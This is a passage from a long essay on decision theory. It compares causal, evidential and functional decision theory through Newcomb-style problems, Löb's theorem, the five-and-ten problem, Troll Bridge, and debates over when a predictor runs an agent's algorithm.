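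Schwarz's answer works only if "her decision function" means whichever function she would be running. If it means the function she actually runs, then an output of "one box" is as impossible for a causal theorist as for anyone else. But causal theorists can easily accept the first reading. They can also imagine a small physical slip in the agent's brain after the prediction, just as a faulty calculator could display 3159 without any change in arithmetic. Either way, they can hold the contents of box B fixed and still recommend two-boxing.

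Demski once argued that causal theorists can't escape the problem, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals must be mathematical ones. Another commenter replied that physicists can describe a system by rules for how its state changes, then ask what would follow if its state were suddenly different. This question has a definite answer, even though the sudden change would break a law of physics. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. He had also said that the difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals seemed damning if some other approach could avoid it. For ordinary choices, CDT seems to avoid it. FDT can too if its defenders accept Schwarz's contingent supposition, but they would then have to stop claiming that an agent's choice is linked to the choices of strangers who happen to run the same function.

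## What goes wrong when an agent can prove what it will do?

An FDT agent has to suppose that her decision function returns outputs it doesn't in fact return, and this gets harder the better she knows herself. If she can predict or prove what she will do, she has to evaluate options she already expects to reject, and what she concludes about them helps determine whether she rejects them. An assumption about what she will do is a fixed point if reasoning from it leads her to act as assumed. In some decision problems no definite choice is a fixed point, so whatever she expects to do, she has reason to do something else. Other problems have several fixed points, and she can get stuck at a bad one.

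### An appointment with Death

The Mount Olympus version of Death in Damascus gives the agent a third place to go. In the older version, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, she can only stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, Death predicts people perfectly and has already written in his appointment book where he will look for her. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000.

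Suppose a CDT agent thinks she will stay with probability p. Since Death's predictions are perfect, p is also the probability that he will look for her in Damascus. She holds that probability fixed and compares

stay: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

flee: p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is sure she will stay, staying looks worthless and fleeing looks worth $999,000, so she decides to flee. Once she is sure she will flee, staying looks worth $1,000,000, so she changes her mind again.

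An FDT agent doesn't go back and forth like this. Death's entry depends on her decision function, so when she supposes that the function returns "flee", she also supposes that the book says Aleppo. Fleeing is then worth −$1,000 and staying is worth $0, whatever she expected to do, so she stays. An EDT agent also stays, as long as she thinks there is some chance of her making either choice.

Gibbard and Harper accept that CDT is unstable here. They think the agent will turn out to have chosen wrongly whatever she does, because she would have lived in the other city. Later causal theorists have looked for a state of mind in which she can stop deliberating. Yudkowsky and Soares report that James Joyce endorses a procedure that brings her to think she is 50.05% likely to stay, at which point staying and fleeing look equally good to her. She then chooses a city using numbers that she can't predict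 but Death can, so she dies anyway, and 49.95% of the time she has also paid for the journey.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a CDT agent would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that even Death can't foresee. If she let the coin choose the city, she would have a real 50% chance of survival, and she values the toss at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. But at p = 50.05%, she also values staying and fleeing at $499,500 each, although she knows that she will die without the coin, so she keeps her dollar. An FDT agent would buy the coin. This looks worse for CDT than the wasted journey, because she turns down a chance of survival that she herself believes in.

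Schwarz has assumed that causal theorists should permit an act only if it is "ratifiable", meaning that it maximises expected utility given that the agent chooses it. Neither choice of city is ratifiable, so on his view the agent should stay undecided, preferring neither option to her indecision. But he points out that in some problems no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable. He isn't sure what to say about these problems, and he wonders whether the right answer would also mean relaxing this requirement in problems where some act meets it.

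Schwarz also says that the simplest argument for two-boxing rests on the general principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act if she knows it would make her worse off than some identifiable alternative. In Death in Damascus, an agent who knows which city she is going to violates this principle whichever city she chooses. A causal theorist who relies on the principle in Newcomb's problem therefore has to qualify it here.

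Programs that learn by trial and error face a similar instability. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that a program that learns the value of each act from its rewards can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Suppose Death always looks in the city where the program usually goes. The program then survives only on its rare experimental trips to the other city. It learns to prefer that city, so Death starts looking there instead.

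### A belief that confirms itself

In Yudkowsky and Soares's *cosmic ray problem*, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. If she learned that she had taken the $100, she would conclude that a ray had hit her, so she values that option at −$900 and takes the $1. If she had instead believed that she almost always takes the $100, she would have valued the $1 at −$999 and taken the $100. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, and EDT gives her no way to get from the worse one to the better one.

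CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because neither theory treats a mere correlation between the agent's choice and the rays as a reason to refuse it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case against EDT. But people who tried to build FDT-like agents using logic ran into much the same problem.

### A program that refers to itself

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 and a technique called quining to show that the self-reference in their formula is harmless.

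A program can produce its own exact text if it contains a template of itself with a gap, and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template. It can't contain its full text in quotation marks, because the quoted text would have to include the quotation itself, and so on without end. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can do anything with its own text that a computer can do with any program's text, including prove theorems about it.

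Knowing what she will do also causes the agent no problem under the published formula, because she sets her output by intervention and uses her graph to work out what follows.

An agent without a graph needs another way to find out what each choice would lead to. She could try to prove it, since the outcome often follows logically from her source code and a description of the world. Researchers around MIRI and Less Wrong have studied such proof-based agents as models of UDT.

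### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example of what can go wrong when an agent can prove what it will do. A program, A, can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and values only money. Another program, U, describes the world and pays out whatever A takes. Each program can refer to the other's source code. A spends a long time searching for proofs. If it finds a proof that taking $5 pays some amount and taking $10 pays less, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

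One would expect A to find no such proof. But let S be this sentence:

S: if A takes $5, U pays 5, and if A takes $10, U pays 0.

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. A finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true too.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. A's own proof system can show this, because the argument uses only the source code.
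6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem (1955) applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and to stronger systems. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, it can already prove S. This is surprising, because one might expect the system to be able to prove that if-then statement for every sentence.

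To prove the theorem, take a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable too. The system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof of L, so it can prove S. We are assuming that S is true if it is provable, so if L is provable, S is true. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and S follows.

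*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same reasoning makes standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. Much of game theory, computer science and philosophy uses these logics to model agents.

A's proof is valid and S is true, but the second half of S is true only because A doesn't take the $10. "If A takes the $10, U pays a billion" is true for the same reason. A goes wrong by treating a conditional like this as a guide to what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant call such proofs spurious. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a Less Wrong post, explains the mistake more simply by noting that A in effect follows the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". By Löb's theorem, an agent with a rule like that will take whatever action the rule mentions, however bad.

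### How much depends on the search?

Löb's theorem in its usual form sets no limit on the length of proofs, but A has to stop searching at some point. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* suggests that the argument may confuse what is provable with what a particular search finds. It adds that an agent that acted only if it found a proof of S could never take the $10, because it would either take the $5 or search forever.

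Demski and Garrabrant's agent has a time limit and a default, so it could take the $10. But the time limit means that each step of the argument has to concern proofs short enough for A to find. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches that applies when the limit is large enough, so A takes the $5 only if it searches long enough.

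The order of the search matters as well. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having A act on any proof that favours the $5 but take the $10 only by default. An agent that looked for any proof about what its acts pay, starting with the shortest, would take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that taking the $10 pays 10. But if we replace U with a program that does the same thing in a more complicated way, that proof gets longer and the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

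In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that gets its proofs from somebody else and acts on any valid proof that a certain act is best. A malicious proof searcher can give it a spurious proof, and the agent will find no error in it. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

Making the agent less certain often doesn't help. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still go wrong when it considers the case where it does. And if it assigns a small probability to a hardware fault, it may conclude that it would take the $10 only if it had malfunctioned, as in the cosmic ray problem.

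Löb's theorem can also produce good outcomes. FairBot is a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two FairBots play each other. If it is provable that both cooperate, each finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable that both cooperate, and they do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have formalised this kind of game theory in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

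### Repairs and their costs

Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes that action. In the five-and-ten problem, A can easily prove that taking the $10 pays 10. If it could also prove S, then taking the $10 would pay both 10 and 0, which is impossible, so A could prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make A take the $10, so A's proof system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the system proves only truths, S isn't provable.

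The rule's drawback is that the agent can never prove which options it will reject, even when this is obvious to everybody else. If its proof system were inconsistent, the rule could also make it do something terrible.

A learning agent can use random exploration instead, taking each act with some small probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses this for agents based on logical induction, which also suffer from spurious counterfactuals. When such an agent considers an act it normally avoids, it has data from times when simpler versions of itself tried the act at random. But exploration sometimes makes the agent take bad acts, and an act may have different results when taken at random than when the agent chooses it deliberately.

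Another repair is for the agent to trust a proof about an act's consequences only if that proof is shorter than any proof that the agent won't do the act. This is meant to exclude conclusions that hold only because the agent won't act that way. But the length of a proof depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as how one writes the axioms or describes the world.

*Modal UDT* avoids limits on proof length by using provability logic, in which □p means that p is provable. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it finds that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the $10 outcome, proves that taking the $10 leads to it, and takes the $10. If its proof system proves only truths, it can't be wrong about the act it chooses, because it does that act and the proven outcome must follow.

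This definition looks circular, because what the agent does depends on what is provable about what it does. A fixed-point theorem of provability logic removes that worry. If we define p by a formula in which p appears only inside □, there is exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. For instance:

- If p is true exactly when □p is true, then p is true, by Löb's theorem.
- If p is true exactly when □p is false, then p is equivalent to the claim that the system is consistent.

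*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses provability logic to show that programs like FairBot always have well-defined actions against one another.

But the unique solution need not be a good one. The agent can only take acts with provable results, so it can't weigh risks. The agent is also an idealisation, because no computer can search through every proof.

### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presents a problem that defeats several of these repairs. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The payoffs are:

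- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent doesn't cross

The agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA) to prove the payoff of each act, and takes the act with the highest provable payoff. This is essentially modal UDT, though Demski now calls it proof-based decision theory because he thinks it isn't centrally a form of UDT.

1. Suppose the agent crosses even though PA proves that crossing pays −10.
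2. It must also have proved that crossing pays 0 or +10, or it would not have crossed.
3. PA can prove that the agent crosses, by following its program. So PA proves that the payoff has two different values, which makes PA inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does pay −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing pays −10.

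The agent stays off the bridge, and Demski objects to its reasoning. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode, as though its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, because Gödel showed that a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove the bridge is safe.

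One commenter thought the reasoning could sound sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner could prove its own consistency. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what follows from a move before deciding that it would be insane. If she starts by assuming that she would have to be insane to make the move, she may avoid a good move only because she expects to avoid it.

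In a version with probabilities, the mistake loses the agent utility. The agent gives probability zero to anything it can disprove. It maximises expected utility, except that a form of the chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar argument from Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing would blow up the bridge.

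The agent still refuses to cross if the explosion would reduce its utility by only 0.000001. This is an outright mistake, because if the agent could weigh the risk, it would cross unless it was at least 99.99999% sure that it would be crossing for a dumb reason.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts crossing at random as a dumb reason. Demski says an agent based on logical induction might cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop, though he omits his proof of this claim. He adds that Eisenstat's problem was originally a counterexample to the repair based on proof length.

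Demski compares the agent to an EDT agent in the smoking lesion. Both add an act to what they know and ask what else they should then believe, so both treat a choice as evidence about a hidden defect in themselves. Agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, a much more common problem, but the rule makes them vulnerable to the troll. Demski concedes that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and he doesn't expect cases like it to be common.

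### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher's *Agent Simulates Predictor* is a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power hurts the agent. The predictor knows only in general terms how she decides and how much computing power she has. She can simulate the predictor completely, so she works out whether box B is full before she chooses. She then sees the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so she gets $1,000. If she hadn't been able to calculate the prediction, she might have taken one box and got $1 million.

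In a formal version, the agent searches all proofs in PA for one showing that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000. The predictor searches only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves is true. Since the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove its result, and therefore whether box B is full. Either way, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can find a short proof of this, so it leaves box B empty.

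If the agent and the predictor swap proof systems, the agent takes one box and gets the million. It can now prove that the predictor's proofs are reliable, and therefore that the predictor will fill box B if the agent one-boxes. In the first version the agent couldn't prove this, so one could argue that it was right to two-box. But it concluded that one-boxing would pay nothing, although an agent that predictably one-boxed would have found a million dollars.

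*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each player gets their own number in dollars, but only if the two numbers total 10 or less. If a human expects a UDT agent to predict her choice, she writes 9, and the UDT agent then does best by writing 1.

### What the published formula avoids

Spurious proofs, Troll Bridge and Agent Simulates Predictor are problems for proof-based agents, built mostly by people sympathetic to FDT. These problems don't refute the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares published, because its formula contains no proof search or chicken rule.

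| Problem | Published formula, with a suitable graph | Proof-based agents |
|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | take $10 | may take $5 without a repair |
| Troll Bridge | cross, if PA is probably consistent | don't cross |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | take one box | take both boxes if they can't prove the predictor reliable |

In Troll Bridge, a suitable graph has no arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of arithmetic, so supposing that she crosses gives her no reason to think arithmetic is less likely to be consistent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the graph has an arrow from her output to the prediction. She takes one box even after calculating the prediction, just as she leaves the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb when she sees that box B is full.

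But the formula avoids these problems only because the agent is given the right graph. If she had to work out the graph by proving what follows from her output, spurious proofs could mislead her again. The evidential version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote has no graph, so it could run into Troll Bridge. These cases show how hard it will be to complete the theory, though they aren't counterexamples to the part that exists.

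### Can an agent be updateless about mathematics?

The proof-based agent in Agent Simulates Predictor loses because it calculates the prediction and then bases its choice on the result. An updateless agent avoids the same mistake with observations by using her prior to choose a policy. If she could also choose as though she hadn't yet done the calculation, she could one-box. This ability is called *logical updatelessness*, and Demski and Garrabrant list it among the main open problems in decision theory. An agent would also need logical updatelessness in order to pay in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi.

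In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Scott Garrabrant explains why this is harder than ignoring observations. In the simple models where researchers can define updatelessness, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only from observation, so she can choose a complete policy then and her later selves can follow it without thinking. But if she also learns logic over time, her later selves will be smarter than she is now. She can't list a response to every theorem they might prove, so she has to hand control to a more powerful program that she doesn't fully understand.

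Löb's theorem also makes it hard to trust such a successor. An agent would like to prove that whatever her successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, she can prove this only about sentences she can already prove. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They study such agents and sketch basic results on when expected utility maximisers, including several versions of UDT, keep their properties over time.

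She also needs a prior that leaves the right mathematical facts uncertain. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tries a method that starts out uncertain about which mathematical theory is true. The attempt fails because the method favours sequences that short programs can produce. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a much longer one. So a powerful enough version of the method predicts distant digits of pi well, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic, and gives almost no weight to the case in which a digit is different.

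In July 2026, in the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai said that the original versions of UDT do update on logical facts. A later version, UDT 2, tried to fix this, but he doesn't find the solution very satisfying, and he thinks progress in the field has significantly stalled. The essayist asked him whether an agent could treat learning a mathematical fact as another experience. The agent could then consider cases where she had miscalculated a digit of pi. But Omega's payments depend on the digit itself, so the agent would still have to consider what would follow if the digit had been different.

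It isn't clear that an agent should want to be updateless about everything. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* agrees that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if she only wants to do best by her prior. But it suggests that in complex environments updateless agents would do worse on average, because bad priors would trap them and they would coordinate less well with each other.

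## When does a prediction depend on the agent's algorithm?

FDT's published formula takes as given the arrow from the agent's decision function to the predictor's forecast, so whoever applies it must decide which forecasts should have one. Soares and Levinstein's test is whether both processes implement the same mathematical function, which is clear enough for two copies of a program. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this test leaves out most predictors, that it makes the right choice depend on trivial physical differences, and that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

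### Predictors who know very little

A predictor can guess what an agent will do without running anything like her algorithm. It might go by her nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or by how she has acted before. It might also have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave the box behind. With the usual sums of money, an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictions are right more than 50.05% of the time, so the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance.

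Suppose the predictor fills box B for Scots and leaves it empty for the English, and that 60% of one-boxers but only 40% of two-boxers are Scots. An EDT agent compares

one box: 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000

two boxes: 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000

and takes one. An FDT agent sees no link between her decision function and anybody's nationality. She treats the difference between 60% and 40% as mere correlation and holds the chance of a full box fixed, so two boxes are worth $1,000 more to her. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

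Several people who commented on his critique thought that two-boxing was obviously right here. Stuart Armstrong wrote that if the predictor goes by nationality, an agent can take both boxes without changing the forecast. Another commenter pointed out that an English agent can't get the million, so she leaves with $1,000 if she takes both boxes and with nothing if she takes one. Under EDT, she should also take both boxes once she knows that she is English and that the predictor goes by nationality, because no English one-boxer finds the box full. So the comparison of $600,000 with $401,000 applies only to an agent who doesn't know her nationality or doesn't know what the predictor looks at. The example is therefore weaker evidence against FDT than it first seems.

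Demski also accepts that FDT may two-box against weak predictors. He suggests that some problems are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT, just as Transparent Newcomb is one for FDT but not for EDT. MacAskill, who saw this reply in draft, answers that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

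He is right that people usually hear how accurate the predictor is, not how she works, but they may be assuming something about her method. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* says that predicting a calculator's answer seems to require knowing which function it computes. Strictly, one could look the answer up instead, but it is hard to see how checking passports could correctly predict people's choices 99% of the time. A useful test, suggested by one of MacAskill's commenters, is how easily the agent could make the predictor wrong. A Scot can make the nationality predictor wrong by deciding to take both boxes, but a predictor who simulated her would have foreseen that decision.

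### How strong must the link be?

Most agents wouldn't know how the predictor works. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability s that a 99% accurate forecast depends on her decision function, and that otherwise her choice doesn't affect the chance that the box is full. Taking one box gains her s × $980,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so she one-boxes if s is above about 0.1%. MacAskill's claim about the vast majority of cases is therefore too strong for agents who are unsure of the method, though it holds for those who know that the predictor uses something like nationality.

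Even nationality might have some link to the agent's function. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and that this is connected to why they two-box. If a Scot who read it supposes that she one-boxes, she may have to suppose that the other readers do too. Whether this matters depends on how the predictor uses the statistics on Scots. If the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, a 10-percentage-point increase adds $100,000 to the expected payoff, far more than the $1,000 in box A. If the predictor fills it whenever most Scots one-box, and 70% already do, the increase makes no difference.

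With these sums, one-boxing pays more on average if the supposed change in output raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. The gap in the nationality example, between 60% and 40%, is 200 times as large. FDT therefore has to distinguish a very weak link from no link at all, and nobody has said how to measure the strength of a link.

It is also unclear whether a prediction based on the agent's past behaviour depends on her algorithm. MacAskill says such predictors do nothing like running it. But the scribe in Paris in Yudkowsky and Soares's example doesn't do any addition either, and her note still depends on the addition function. If the agent's earlier choices came from the function she is running now, a forecast based on them depends on that function too. But the forecast depends on today's output only if supposing a different output today also changes what the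 function returned on earlier occasions, and FDT leaves open whether it does.

### Sharp thresholds

MacAskill next considers a physical process S, such as the lesion in the smoking case, that makes people more likely to one-box and also determines whether box B is full. FDT recommends two-boxing, because S is only a common cause. Now suppose someone looks at S and fills the box if S will make the agent one-box. MacAskill presumes defenders of FDT would want the agent to one-box, because someone is now making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that this should matter, especially if the person filling the box barely understands what she is doing.

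Vaniver replies that FDT's advice wouldn't change. The decision doesn't affect S, whoever looks at it, so the graph still has no arrow from the agent's function to the box. This seems right, because somebody who reads S is like the predictor who goes by nationality, and FDT doesn't give special treatment to forecasts that people make.

MacAskill's other version, which is harder to answer, uses a series of cases in which S itself becomes slightly more complicated each time, until it is a full model of the agent. At some point FDT has to switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that such a tiny physical change could matter that much.

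Defenders answer that every decision theory has sharp thresholds. Vaniver gives the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels who switches when the price of one rises slightly above the price of the other. Demski says CDT's recommendation can also change when a small adjustment to a coin changes which of two causal structures an agent probably faces, even if all the correlations stay the same. Armstrong makes a similar point about an agent who isn't sure whether she faces Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion. Her best choice changes abruptly as the probability of one rises.

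In these examples the options are almost equally good at the point where the advice changes, so a traveller who picks the wrong hotel there loses only a penny. In MacAskill's series the difference may be large. If S either computes the agent's function or doesn't, and predicts her with 99% accuracy throughout, then under FDT one tiny change turns one-boxing from a loss of $1,000 into a gain of $979,000. A causal influence can also appear suddenly, as when a loose wire touches its terminal, but that change has a visible effect, such as a lamp lighting up. In MacAskill's series nobody could tell from the predictor's record where the switch occurred.

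The reply would succeed if dependence came in degrees, because the gain from one-boxing would then rise gradually with dependence and become positive at some point. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a predictor's errors to weaken dependence, but they don't say how much a half-finished model of an agent depends on her decision function.

### Two calculators

MacAskill argues that no fact settles whether two processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in the foreign country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

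MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and which algorithms they run depends on how we interpret their outputs. The same would be true of a predictor who simulates the agent. The agent should then take one box if we interpret the predictor as having run her algorithm, and both if we interpret the predictor as having run a different one.

Armstrong replied in 2019 that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that relabeling the outputs of one gives the outputs of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. An agent whose simulation answers in French can still work out what follows if she returns "two boxes" and it returns "deux boîtes". The simulation may run faster than she does or use less power, but neither difference affects what is in the box.

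A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay on Less Wrong worked through a similar case without assuming that the two algorithms are the same. The agent, a program written in C, faces a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, which is written in a language identical to C except that upper and lower case are swapped. The agent is in a red room and the twin is in a blue one.

1. She supposes that FDT cooperates in her situation.
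2. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation gives another valid computation, so FDT also cooperates in the situation where she is in the blue room and her twin is in the red one.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates too.
4. The same reasoning shows that if FDT defects in her situation, both of them defect. She therefore cooperates.

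Relabelling adds a step to the argument but doesn't change its conclusion. An agent can use any interpretation that lets her infer one output from the other, so the calculators alone don't make FDT's advice indeterminate. But this agent reasons by proof, so she would need protection against spurious proofs. She also needs her twin's program to be a translation of her own, and very few predictors run such a program.

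### One system, many algorithms

MacAskill says the best response would be a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm, but he doubts that one is available. On most accounts, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be suitably mapped to the algorithm's states, and many such mappings usually exist. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

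A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggests using the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. Chalmers describes a computation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and rules for how those states change together. A physical system implements the computation if its parts and their states correspond to those of the computation and would follow the rules from any starting state, including states the system never enters. This excludes contrived mappings. One can match the past states of a rock to the steps of any program, but the rock wouldn't have gone through the right steps if it had started differently.

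The commenter answers MacAskill's example by saying that, on this account, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. If the foreign calculator has an extra part that flips the sign, the two still share the computation that does the adding.

Chalmers's account answers the worry about the economy only in part. Matching all the workings of a human brain is so demanding that no part of the economy is likely to do it by accident. But Chalmers accepts that one system can implement many computations. A brain implements a detailed one that includes every neuron, along with a great many simpler ones that omit most of that detail, and FDT needs a way to pick out which of these is the agent's decision function. Hardly any predictor shares the detailed one. But if the decision function is just "compare two numbers and return the larger", then an auction house comparing bids of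 $990,000 and $11,000 runs the same computation on the same input as an agent in Newcomb's problem. Under FDT, the agent would then have to suppose that if she took both boxes, the auction house would sell to the lower bidder.

Chalmers's account also makes the difficulty with weak predictors worse. Yudkowsky and Soares require only that two processes compute the same function, so two programs that sort a list by different methods would meet their requirement. On Chalmers's account, these programs implement different computations because their parts work differently. A predictor who deduced the agent's choice by a shortcut would therefore not be running the agent's algorithm, even if the predictor never made a mistake.

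Demski agrees that the multiplicity of algorithms is one of the main obstacles, and says that a successful account shouldn't have this consequence. He also thinks there are other reasons we need some fact about which computations are running, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. But to establish suffering, it may be enough that a certain computation is running somewhere in the organism, along with any number of others, whereas FDT has to pick out one of them as the agent's decision.

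Demski also suggests that the dependence could be part of what the agent believes, with no further fact for her to discover. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* similarly says that subjunctive dependence exists "in the map, and not the territory". Bayesians already allow reasonable people to start from different probabilities, but Demski admits that adding more indeterminacy is still a drawback.

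In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose causal graph has no arrow from her algorithm to a simulator's forecast can follow FDT perfectly, take both boxes and find box B empty. Defenders of FDT will want to say that she drew the wrong graph, but that is hard to defend if the graph only represents her beliefs. Evidence can correct her beliefs about how often the forecasts are right, but a gene test and a simulation with the same accuracy would have identical track records, so she can't tell from those records which of them should get an arrow.

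### Similar algorithms and the return of EDT

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the problem goes beyond deciding when two algorithms are the same, because most of the processes that matter to an agent are only similar to her own algorithm. He asks whether changing his algorithm would change his brother's, or that of an almost exact copy of himself. A predictor is also unlikely to run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm. He concludes that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor's simulation is exact.

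The obvious solution is to use correlation. The agent estimates how likely her twin is to cooperate given that her own function returns "cooperate", and given that it returns "defect". Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT then becomes updateless EDT, the version of EDT that chooses by the prior. Such an agent counts correlations that FDT was designed to ignore, as his examples of the two-boxing gene and the algorithm that reads the lesion show. The two theories differ if the agent can't tell by introspection which gene or lesion she has.

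| Case | FDT as its defenders intend it | Updateless EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, forecast by simulation | one box | one box |
| Newcomb, forecast by gene | two boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain |

Somebody who likes EDT's advice may not mind this result. But then she has no reason to call her theory FDT, and she can't use the smoking lesion against EDT.

To avoid the collapse, FDT needs a measure of similarity that isn't just correlation and that ignores irrelevant features, such as whether two people make similar jokes. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there could be one. Suppose that the twin in the twin prisoner's dilemma is an inexact copy who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time. Applying FDT requires working out how much of this agreement comes from shared reasoning. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent should cooperate if the twin's choice would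 follow a change in her function's output with a probability above 0.1%, and otherwise defect. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT's verdicts, leaves this objection aside because its author doesn't know enough about research on logical counterfactuals.

Bentham's Bulldog also finds it implausible that an agent's choice should depend on whether the predictor uses a gene test or a simulation if the two always give the same forecast. One reader on Less Wrong replied that FDT needn't distinguish them. If the simulation is wrong exactly when people act against their gene, its forecast depends on the gene and not the decision, so the agent should two-box in both cases. This is a good reply if the forecasts are sometimes wrong. If neither method ever errs, there are no such cases, and FDT still recommends one-boxing for the simulation and two-boxing for the gene test.

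### A twin who defects

Bentham's Bulldog describes another case, in which whether two agents run the same algorithm seems to depend on what one of them does. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who is psychologically identical to her until the moment of choice, and the twin defects. She should then defect too, since cooperating would only lose her money. But if she defects, they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect.

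One could object that if she knows what he did, they have different information and so can't be running the same algorithm on the same input. Bentham's Bulldog therefore assumes that she doesn't base her choice on his, and asks what she has most reason to do given all the facts.

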